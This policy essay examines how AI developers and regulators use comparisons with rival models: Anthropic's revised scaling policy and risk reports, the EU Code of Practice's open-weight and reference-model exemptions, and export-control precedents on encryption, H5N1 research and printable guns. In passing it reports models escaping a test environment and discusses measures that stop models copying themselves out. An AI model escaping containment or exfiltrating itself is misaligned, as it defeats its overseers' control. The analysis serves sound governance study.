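| All five carry on | 2% | 9.6% |
| One pauses, and the others do not react | 2% | 7.8% |
| One pauses, and the others become less careful without it | 3% | 11.5% |
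| One pauses, and the race slows down | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| All five pause | 0% | 0% |

A pause by one developer increases overall risk only if the risk from each of the others rises by more than a quarter, to above about 2.5%. If the developer that pauses is half as dangerous as the rest, an increase of an eighth is enough. Anthropic's stronger claim therefore holds only if its presence makes each rival noticeably safer.

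There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like the RSP within months of its first version, and some companies have built classifiers similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic has also been influenced by others, as when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to examine its own evaluations.

But Anthropic also makes its rivals faster. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report, other developers train on its models' answers without permission, use Claude in their own research, and pick up its methods as they spread, while its commercial success attracts investment to the field. He adds that competitors, OpenAI in particular, push harder when they are behind. In February, Anthropic called such acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat".

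Nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know which row of the table is most accurate. The collective-action argument is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would achieve much, but it doesn't show that carrying on makes the world safer. Every developer that considers itself more careful than average can also make this argument, and if all five believe this about themselves, they will all carry on.

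Everyone in the dispute should prefer the last row. *marginal risk is bs* complains that institutions use marginal risk to excuse unacceptable risks. That complaint is most convincing when applied to this row, because five companies that each calculate their own small share will never compare 9.6% with zero. A defender can correctly answer that no single company gets to choose that row, but a company can make an offer to the others.

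### What Anthropic offers its competitors

Anthropic makes three such offers in an appendix to the policy. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

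In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The next commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary.

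Finally, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This commitment is not limited to highly capable models, but Anthropic does not promise to delay anything to meet it.

Neither promise of delay applies if a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe. The collective-action argument describes this situation, and with several companies near the frontier it may well be the usual one. A single careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Secrecy has the same effect, because the promise binds Anthropic only when it has strong evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

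The commitments may soon matter. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. If a model that does meet it is imminent, whether the first promise binds Anthropic depends on how far behind its competitors are. OpenAI's models are close enough that "clear evidence" of a lasting lead would be hard to find.

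### What now checks a marginal argument

The policy still lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, but Anthropic must do so more openly than the old footnote required. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must say so even when the model's marginal contribution is small.

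The first of these reports, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose that Anthropic's own risk is 1% and each of the other four developers has a risk of 2%. The absolute risk in Anthropic's sense is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, while the actual total is 8.7%. A good result therefore shows only that the world would be fairly safe if everyone behaved like Anthropic. The measure's great advantage is that it is not subject to baseline drift, because a reckless rival cannot make Anthropic's result look better.

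When Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the report also needs explicit approval from both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors.

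These are real obstacles, since two bodies would have to endorse the statement that the industry is dangerous and that Anthropic should continue anyway. But Anthropic decides whether it meets the conditions. The policy doesn't define a "major role", and it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A marginal argument doesn't by itself require an external review, which Anthropic must arrange only if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for one.

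Williams and Freund defend the rewrite partly by arguing that the old exception tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. The new rules instead tempt Anthropic to rate the absolute risk as low, because then it doesn't have to provide a comparison with competitors, and its Board and Trust don't have to vote.

### The ratings so far

In a February report, Anthropic rated all its main risks as low or very low. The highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", was for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop AI would do society more good than harm, given these low risks and the benefits it could provide as a leading company. It did not base this conclusion on its competitors being worse. The report includes a section on benefits, such as safety methods that others have adopted and Anthropic's support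 for California's AI safety law. Anthropic remarks that this section may become "more load-bearing" if risks rise.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use but was not slowing development in general. Mowshowitz welcomes the coverage of both absolute and marginal risk in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. The report's overall case was again a cost-benefit one. Since neither this report nor the previous one rates the industry-wide risk as high, Anthropic has not yet had to put a marginal argument through the extra checks.

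Everything therefore depends on the ratings, which outsiders dispute. METR, the nonprofit that also reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, had access to unpublished material when it examined the February report's section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the rating of "very low". Mowshowitz is inclined to call the August risk from misalignment "medium". He points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these ratings, and that Anthropic later raised one of its own February ratings from "very low" to "low". He also doubts that a company can judge objectively whether its own existence passes a cost-benefit test. The Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

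Critics have nevertheless drawn much of their material from the reports. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed embarrassing failures it could have withheld.

### The promise people thought they had

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund answer that the exception had always made the commitment to pause conditional. They also concede that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them. Anyone who read Anthropic's summary but missed its footnote would have misunderstood the policy.

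Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic will face much less reaction if it reports a high risk and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and it might have moved others to act, an outcome in one of the lower rows of the table. They are less troubled than some critics because they never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as Board approval for every model above a certain capability.

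They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since done more of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken towards them voluntarily.

Mowshowitz suspects more generally that a company will change a threshold if its model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, however much it contributes. That made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic still declared in November that it had reached it, so the company did not avoid an awkward announcement here by revising the threshold.

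Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, Amodei announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even under the old commitment. This pause is narrower than the one Anthropic used to promise, which covered training as well as deployment. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. It is also free to resume, because outside the scenarios in the appendix the policy does not require any particular safeguard before a pause ends.

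## The EU Code of Practice: exemptions tied to other models

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for comparing themselves with rivals, and they mostly interpret those rules themselves. In the European Union, developers can use two comparison rules that independent experts drafted and a regulator supervises. Both are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dated 10 July 2025. One exempts a model from security requirements if an open-weight model is more capable. The other reduces outside scrutiny of a model that is about as safe as an earlier one.

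The Code is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's underlying definition also has a floating baseline, since it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition alone, a model could leave the regulated class as better ones appeared. The computing threshold mostly prevents this, because the amount of computing that went into a finished model doesn't change.

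### Better weights for free

Commitment 6 of the chapter requires developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. Developers must defend at least against insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them, checking employees' backgrounds and staging mock attacks.

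These security requirements do not apply if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already available for free.

To use the exemption, a developer compares a single version of its own model with a single version of an open model, as the Code's glossary requires. The developer's version must be inferior, so a tie is not enough. The commitment doesn't specify a benchmark, a margin of error, a minimum number of tests or the capabilities to compare.

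Suppose a closed model is the best in the world at biology but trails an open model in programming, mathematics and hacking. It is inferior on average, so its developer might stop protecting its weights. A stricter reading would require the model to be inferior in every capability that bears on a systemic risk. A recital supports this reading, because under it the whole chapter is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But the commitment itself does not include this condition.

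The glossary defines "model" as a model with systemic risk, so arguably the open model must be in that class too. Kimi K2.5 took about 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold. On a literal reading, it would not count for the exemption unless the Commission classified it as a systemic risk on other grounds. But the amount of computing used in training makes no difference to a thief, so developers have a good argument for counting such models anyway.

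The exemption applies even if the open model's developer did not follow the Code. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign it, according to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The exemption also applies if the developer did not release the weights on purpose. If a thief stole a leading model and posted its weights online, every weaker closed model would become exempt from the duty to guard against theft.

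### Protected in 2025, exempt in 2026

Suppose a developer released a closed model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and protected its weights as the Code requires. GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026. In the AI Security Institute's tests, it tied with Opus 4.5 on simulated networks but matched the newer Opus 4.6 on short tasks. The developer could have argued for the exemption then, and a regulator could reasonably have disagreed. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs like the much stronger Mythos 5. That settled the question, at least for hacking. The duty to protect the weights would have lasted between seven months and a year.

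The developer gained the exemption without doing anything, and its model is as capable as it was in 2025. The exemption is permanent for that version because nobody can recall Kimi's weights. The duty applies again only if the developer improves the model until it is at least as capable as every open model.

This floating baseline is still easier to defend than the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Those concern safeguards against misuse, where an attacker may not know about the unprotected model or be able to run it. Someone who can steal weights from a guarded data centre can certainly download an open model. If the exemption counted only the open models of July 2025, companies would have to spend money guarding obsolete weights indefinitely, with almost no gain in protection against theft.

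However, Commitment 6 covers more than theft. It also requires developers to isolate models so they can't copy themselves out, and to check training data for signs of tampering. These measures address sabotage and models that act against their operators, and a better open model doesn't reduce either danger. A less capable model that escaped from its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, could still attack real systems. If the exemption covered only the measures against theft, developers would keep most of the savings and these other precautions would stay in place.

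### Which model can be the reference

The "similarly safe or safer" rule compares a new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk, such as hacking or biological weapons. An older model can serve as the reference under three conditions:

1. It came onto the market before 10 July 2025, or its developer completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.
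2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the older model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The second condition rules out most rivals' models. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, but about another developer's model only if they have everything they would need for a full assessment, including the weights. An open-weight model might qualify if its maker also shared the details of its training and safeguards. In practice, the baseline will usually be the developer's own earlier model. The date in the first condition allows models that were never assessed under the Code to serve as baselines, but it excludes any newer unassessed models.

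The new model must then pass three tests. First, the developer must look for ways the model could cause harm and find none that differ materially from those of the reference. Second, the developer runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks, and the new model may not score higher than the reference on any of them, except "within a negligible margin of error". Third, the developer must know of no other difference, such as in safeguards or access to tools, that could materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which should make the tests harder to pass, but may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.

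If the model passes, the developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the updates it would otherwise have to give the AI Office every six months on its most capable models.

The developer must still evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers based on what a model can do. These tiers are closer to an absolute criterion, and they limit how far a series of comparisons between models could go wrong. But the developer sets the tiers, and outside evaluators are the main check on whether it applies them honestly.

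### Four models in a row

If a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next one, small increases can build up. No clause expressly forbids this, and the Code can be read two ways.

The lenient reading starts from the definition of the full assessment, which has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. A developer takes all four steps for a similarly safe model too, and the AI Office receives the report. Since the Code never required outside evaluators for that model, the developer can claim to have completed the assessment.

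The strict reading relies on a clause about reference models that lose their status. When that happens, a developer that relied on the model has six months to find another reference or complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. If the skipped checks are parts of the full assessment, a developer that skipped them has not completed it, and its model cannot be a reference. This seems the better reading because it follows the Code's description of those checks and fits the chapter's purpose, but a developer could adopt the lenient reading in good faith.

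Suppose a developer releases models A, B, C and D, which score 50, 52, 54 and 56 on a hacking benchmark. The developer treats a gain of up to two points as too small to matter. Model A has been through the full assessment, including outside evaluation.

| Model | Score | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| B | 52 | Passes against A | Passes against A |
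| C | 54 | Passes against B | Fails against A, so needs the full assessment |
| D | 56 | Passes against C | Passes against C, if C's risk was acceptable |

Under the lenient reading, D is six points above A, the last model that outside evaluators examined. That is three times the gain that the developer considers negligible, and a tenth model could be 18 points above A. If A came out before July 2025, outside evaluators may not have examined any of the models. Under the strict reading, no model that skips outside evaluation can be more than two points above one that had it.

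The strict reading does not limit the total increase either, because C can become a new reference and the scores can keep climbing as long as each full assessment finds the risk acceptable. But someone outside the company looks at the model every few steps. In this example, that requires one extra round of testing, and under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

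The two readings also differ if A turns out to be unsafe. Under the strict reading, B loses its reference and the developer has six months to respond, while D depends on C, which had its own assessment. Under the lenient reading, the developer could argue that B remains a valid reference until its own six months run out, that C then has another six, and so on, so that D might go unchecked for 18 months. The third condition for reference models counters this argument, because a problem with A would be a reasonable ground for doubting B and C at the same time.

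Many upgrades are not new models in this sense. Commission guidelines, which METR quotes in the November revision of a template for developers, treat everything built on the same large initial training run as one model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the two would count as one model. The developer would then have to repeat the full assessment if an upgrade materially changed the model's capabilities. If the developer compared each upgrade only with the previous version, a series of small upgrades could add up to a material change from the last fully assessed version without prompting a new full assessment.

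### A template and a company policy

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) includes both of the Code's rules. It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, not as a real company's policy, and any company may copy it. It is more lenient than the Code in one respect, because it allows "lighter-touch evaluations" for similarly safe models, whereas the Code waives only outside evaluations.

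The template's version of the security exemption is also ambiguous. It requires strong security only if a model's abilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". METR presumably means models that no open model surpasses, but the phrase also covers any model that beats a single weak open model, as nearly every closed model does. A company that copied the sentence could end up promising far more protection than the Code requires. The November revision has the same ambiguity. In that revision, METR added that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

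Among companies' own policies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the Code's exemption. It keeps the provision for lowering security when comparable public models have less, and it also lets the company accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. Both provisions are wider than the Code's exemption because the other model only has to be about as capable, not more capable, and need not have open weights. Neither provision would by itself release Google from Commitment 6.

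Google DeepMind's framework, though, treats small steps as the strict reading does. To decide whether an upgraded model needs a new assessment, the company compares it with the last version that had one. Gains too small to matter individually therefore add up until they trigger an assessment.

Outsiders may not learn which companies use the Code's exemption. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its public summary under the Code, but companies may leave out details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. The confidential report to the AI Office may not reveal this either. A developer must justify in that report its use of a reference model, but the Code has no such requirement for the open-weight exemption. The developer only has to record its key decisions and provide the information on request.

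### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The open-weight exemption does not cover safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring. OpenAI's framework would allow a developer to weaken these because a rival's are weak. Williams and colleagues find the Code less clear about whether developers may do this than it is about security. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the group that drafted the chapter, so the uncertainty probably isn't due to careless reading.

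The Code's text supports arguments both for and against letting a developer cite other models when assessing its own model's risks. A developer must show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which suggests that a rival's failings are irrelevant. But it must also take account of information from outside the model, and the Code's examples include market analyses of what other models can do. The Code describes the danger from biological weapons as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. If an open model has already lowered those barriers, a developer could argue that its own model does not lower them further.

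Google DeepMind already reasons in this way about misuse. Under its framework, the marginal risk of a release is likely to be low if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The framework does not list this factor for models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. That omission is sensible, since those risks add up across companies.

The Commission can now settle these questions. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can therefore ask why a developer considers its model inferior to an open one, and test the claim. It can also reject the lenient reading of the reference rule the first time a developer relies on it. Because the Code is only one way to show compliance, the Commission could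 find that a developer broke the AI Act even if an exemption in the Code applied.

A recall works less well against an open-weight model, because people could probably still download the weights somewhere. Closed models that had become exempt because of the open-weight model would then stay exempt. If the Commission wanted them protected again, it would have to change the exemption.

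## Encryption code, flu research and gun files: when publication ends export control

Under the EU Code, a developer no longer has to guard a model's weights against theft once someone publishes a better model. Export law has worked similarly for decades. Governments require a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, including designs, instructions and software as well as physical goods. But the United States mostly drops this requirement for anything already public.

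Two sets of American rules exempt published information. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons.

### What counts as published

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. The examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the rule, include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A manuscript that a researcher sends to a journal or to co-authors also counts, provided the researcher intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Published material falls outside the regulations, so nobody needs a licence under them to send it abroad.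 (Classified information follows other rules, even after a leak.)

The EAR generally don't require a publisher to ask the government first. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) includes answers to common questions, including one for a researcher who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign publisher. The researcher needs no licence, because the exemption also covers technology "made public by the transaction in question". The answer changes if an employer or sponsor has restricted publication. A researcher may therefore need a licence to share a result with one foreign company in confidence, but not to publish it.

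The exemption is looser than the marginal criteria in AI companies' policies because it counts the new release itself as already available, so information can qualify even when publishing it adds a great deal of risk.

The arms rule is stricter about who may publish. Its similar list includes bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, and it also exempts university research that scientists ordinarily share. But NASA's *ITAR Definitions* summarises the rule as saying that unlimited release in any other form puts information in the public domain only after the responsible US agency has approved it. In June 2015 the State Department proposed to require approval more generally. Export Law Blog called this a catch-22, because even a picture of a B-52 bomber would not be in the public domain until the government had authorised its release. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*,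 a 2026 copy of the rule, still contains the old list.

### Why the law lets go

One reason for the exemption is free speech. American courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", or requiring permission before publication. Congress had similar concerns when it limited the emergency powers on which the EAR rested in the 1990s. Those limits barred presidents from restricting exports of information but left room for controls on national-security grounds, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) explained.

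The other reason is that a licence requirement can't stop a foreign government from reading a book in an American library, so it would mostly burden people who obey the law. The EAR of the 1990s applied the same logic to products that foreign buyers could already get elsewhere.

Publication, like the release of model weights, is a one-way ratchet. Section 734.7 has no provision for restoring control if an author later deletes the web page, so the stock of exempt information keeps growing. But the government can still change which kinds of item qualify for the exemption, and it has done so for encryption software and gun files.

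### Four pages of encryption code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department, which then treated encryption as a munition, whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he did, for his academic paper as well as his computer code. He sued in 1995, and a few months later the department conceded that the paper was not subject to export controls.

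Most of what a reader needed to use Snuffle was already public. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which it is very hard to work out the input. Anyone could get these functions, and Bernstein had found a way to build an encryption system around them. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), he meant it partly to show that the rules' distinction between encryption and hash functions was absurd.

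In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempted software that was already public, so the government excluded encryption software from the exemption to keep it controlled. Clinton's order stated that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. This is the opposite of a marginal criterion, because it disregards what others have already released. The order also stated that the government was controlling the software because of what it could do, not because of the information in it.

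The new rule still exempted print, so anyone could send a book of encryption code abroad but needed a licence to send the same code on a disk or post it online. In court, the government's lawyers admitted that a reader with a little more time and skill could turn the printed code into a working program, so the rule mainly hindered people with little skill. Judge Marilyn Patel replied that the people who posed the greater threat would probably make the effort. In August 1997 she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

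The government appealed, arguing that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. In May 1999 two of three judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations, and that a text keeps its protection even if it also performs a function. They objected mainly to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse any export that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, the 90-day deadline no longer applied if they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the decision.

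In dissent, Judge Nelson compared encryption code to a tool for building a machine and argued that the overwhelming majority of people who receive it want to use it, not discuss it. This seems right about most users, but a scientist who does want to discuss the code still has to ask permission. The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, deserves the same protection, and a licensing scheme with clear standards and prompt review might have survived.

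The ruling never became a lasting precedent. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the court withdrew it after the government asked for a rehearing before eleven judges, and the government then loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone export open-source encryption code without a review if they emailed the government a copy or a web address by the time of export.

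Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised that the regulator did not want an email whenever researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) recounts that Judge Patel relied on such promises to dismiss the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government concretely threatened to enforce the rules against him.

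The government has since relaxed its controls further. Under *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, the current rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), public source code is outside the EAR, and the publisher has to email the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Officials learn from the email where the code is, but it gives them no power to stop the code from spreading.

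While the stricter control lasted, it most clearly affected law-abiding people. The appeals court found ample evidence that cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. Some control remains even after publication. An encryption program that anyone can download may stay under the EAR if its source code is secret, although mass-market products and many others qualify for easier treatment. The developer can end that control by publishing the source code too, so developers have an incentive to give foreign users more.

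### A licence for a flu paper

The H5N1 bird flu virus kills a large share of the people who catch it, but as of 2011 nearly all of them had caught it from birds. That September, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. The change took as few as five mutations. In December, an American advisory board recommended that journals remove crucial details from his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, but it reversed this advice in March 2012.

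The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish in the American journal *Science*, citing a 2009 EU regulation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The regulation covers dangerous flu viruses and related technical data. According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, EU law exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research" that is not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Fouchier planned to publish without a licence, risking up to six years in prison, but then applied under protest. He received the licence on 27 April, and the paper appeared in June.

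Erasmus sued to establish that publishing its H5N1 study had never required an export license. It argued that the study was basic research into how the virus passes between mammals, and that the methods were already well known. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court considered making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal", beyond basic research. The court also held that judges should read the exemptions strictly, and that scientists can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

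Fouchier had weakened his case by also presenting the study as useful for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Nearly all biologists describe their work this way when they apply for funding, so under the court's reading the exemption covers little life science research. The argument about known methods is less convincing, because someone could know every method and still not know the particular mutations that made this paper valuable and dangerous.

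In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, which left nothing to sue about. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) interviews Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch academy's code of conduct for biosecurity. He explained that the court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. A scientist who wants an answer would have to go to court before applying. Most people involved assumed that the requirement still stood, and the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling left its export control system in place.

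Dutch scientists face a different rule from their American colleagues. Under the EAR, a paper is exempt as soon as publication is planned. The Dutch authorities treated publication as the export, so the public-domain exemption could cover only information that was already public. This gave the government a chance to refuse before the information was irreversibly released.

The licence was granted, and it delayed the paper by a few weeks at most. Once *Science* had published the paper, export control no longer restricted the information in it, because anyone who passed it on could rely on the public-domain exemption. The licence requirement matters mainly for later papers. Fouchier estimated that it could apply to hundreds a year across the EU, but it does not cover every dangerous virus. He pointed out that the EU's list did not include H7N9, another bird flu, which infected 135 people and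 killed 43 of them in 2013.

Van der Bruggen also pointed out that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally export nothing, although the journal's website would make the paper available worldwide within minutes. Fouchier had already presented his first results at a conference in Malta, and van der Bruggen thought it would be "a bit ridiculous" to require an export licence for a conference talk.

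### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, because posting them might be an unlicensed export of arms data. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and posted copies elsewhere.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was restraining its speech. The State Department read the arms rule to mean that posting information online put it in the public domain only if the government had approved the release, so the group could not remove the files from export control by posting them. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. It gave more weight to national security than to a temporary limit on speech, and did not decide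 whether the Constitution protected the files.

The government changed its position in 2018 and agreed in a settlement to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the ITAR to the EAR, under which anyone could have ended control over a gun file by posting it. To prevent this, the Commerce Department wrote an exception into § 734.7. The states also challenged the transfer, which did not take effect for gun files until 2021, after another appeals court ruled that judges could not review it.

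Under the exception, software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the working mechanism), stays under export control even after someone posts it on the internet. The exception covers only software or technology that is in an electronic format, such as the G-code that directs a machine tool, and "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar equipment. This rule applies the government's argument against Bernstein, that function matters more than information, to a much smaller class. It does not cover a gunsmithing manual or an article about how the Liberator works.

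A control on a narrow class of files is easier to get around. A publisher could offer a design that needs one more conversion before a printer can use it, and argue that the file is not "ready". Printed listings of the same instructions also seem to fall outside the exception, because it applies only to posting on the internet. As with encryption, a person with some skill and patience can convert the design or turn the printed listing back into a file.

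The exception can keep an established American website from offering the files without a licence, which makes a reliable version harder for a casual searcher to find. It can't remove the copies people made in 2013, and a determined searcher can look on foreign sites or ask someone who has a copy. The exception probably does more to slow the spread of new designs, which don't yet have thousands of copies.

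### Exceptions by kind of item

These disputes left different rules for different items:

| Item | Permission before publication | Control after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Most unclassified technology under the EAR | Not needed | None |
| Encryption source code using standard methods | Not needed | None |
| Encryption source code using non-standard methods | Not needed, but the publisher must notify the government | None |
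| Encryption program with secret source code | A licence or a licence exception, unless it is a mass-market product | Continues, with the same exception |
| Machine-ready gun files | Needed to post them online | Continues |
| Research on a listed virus, as the Dutch government reads EU law | Needed, unless the research is basic | None |

A government can keep legal control over published material, even where publication ends most control in practice, by excluding one kind of item from the general exemption. That control still binds companies and websites the government can find. It also removes an incentive to publish. A person can ordinarily escape export control by releasing material to everyone, but under the gun exception the publisher and any website that copies the file remain subject to it.

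The effect of such an exception depends on whom the government wants to stop. Patel's objection to the encryption rule was strong because the government feared foreign states and organised terrorists, who could type in a few pages of code. The worry about printable guns is more about people who could not design a gun themselves, and a small obstacle may deter some of them. Model weights, which an American rule brought under export control in 2025, are like the gun files in that people can use them without understanding how they work. A small obstacle to obtaining the weights would not stop an expert, but it might deter some novices, and OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, concerns novices.

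An exception also restricts free speech. The encryption exception covered a whole field of research, and scientists spent years asking permission or keeping quiet. The gun exception avoids most of this because it doesn't cover explanation and discussion. It is still uncertain how far the Constitution allows a government to restrict a file because of what the file does, since the court withdrew the Bernstein ruling, which had not addressed object code anyway.

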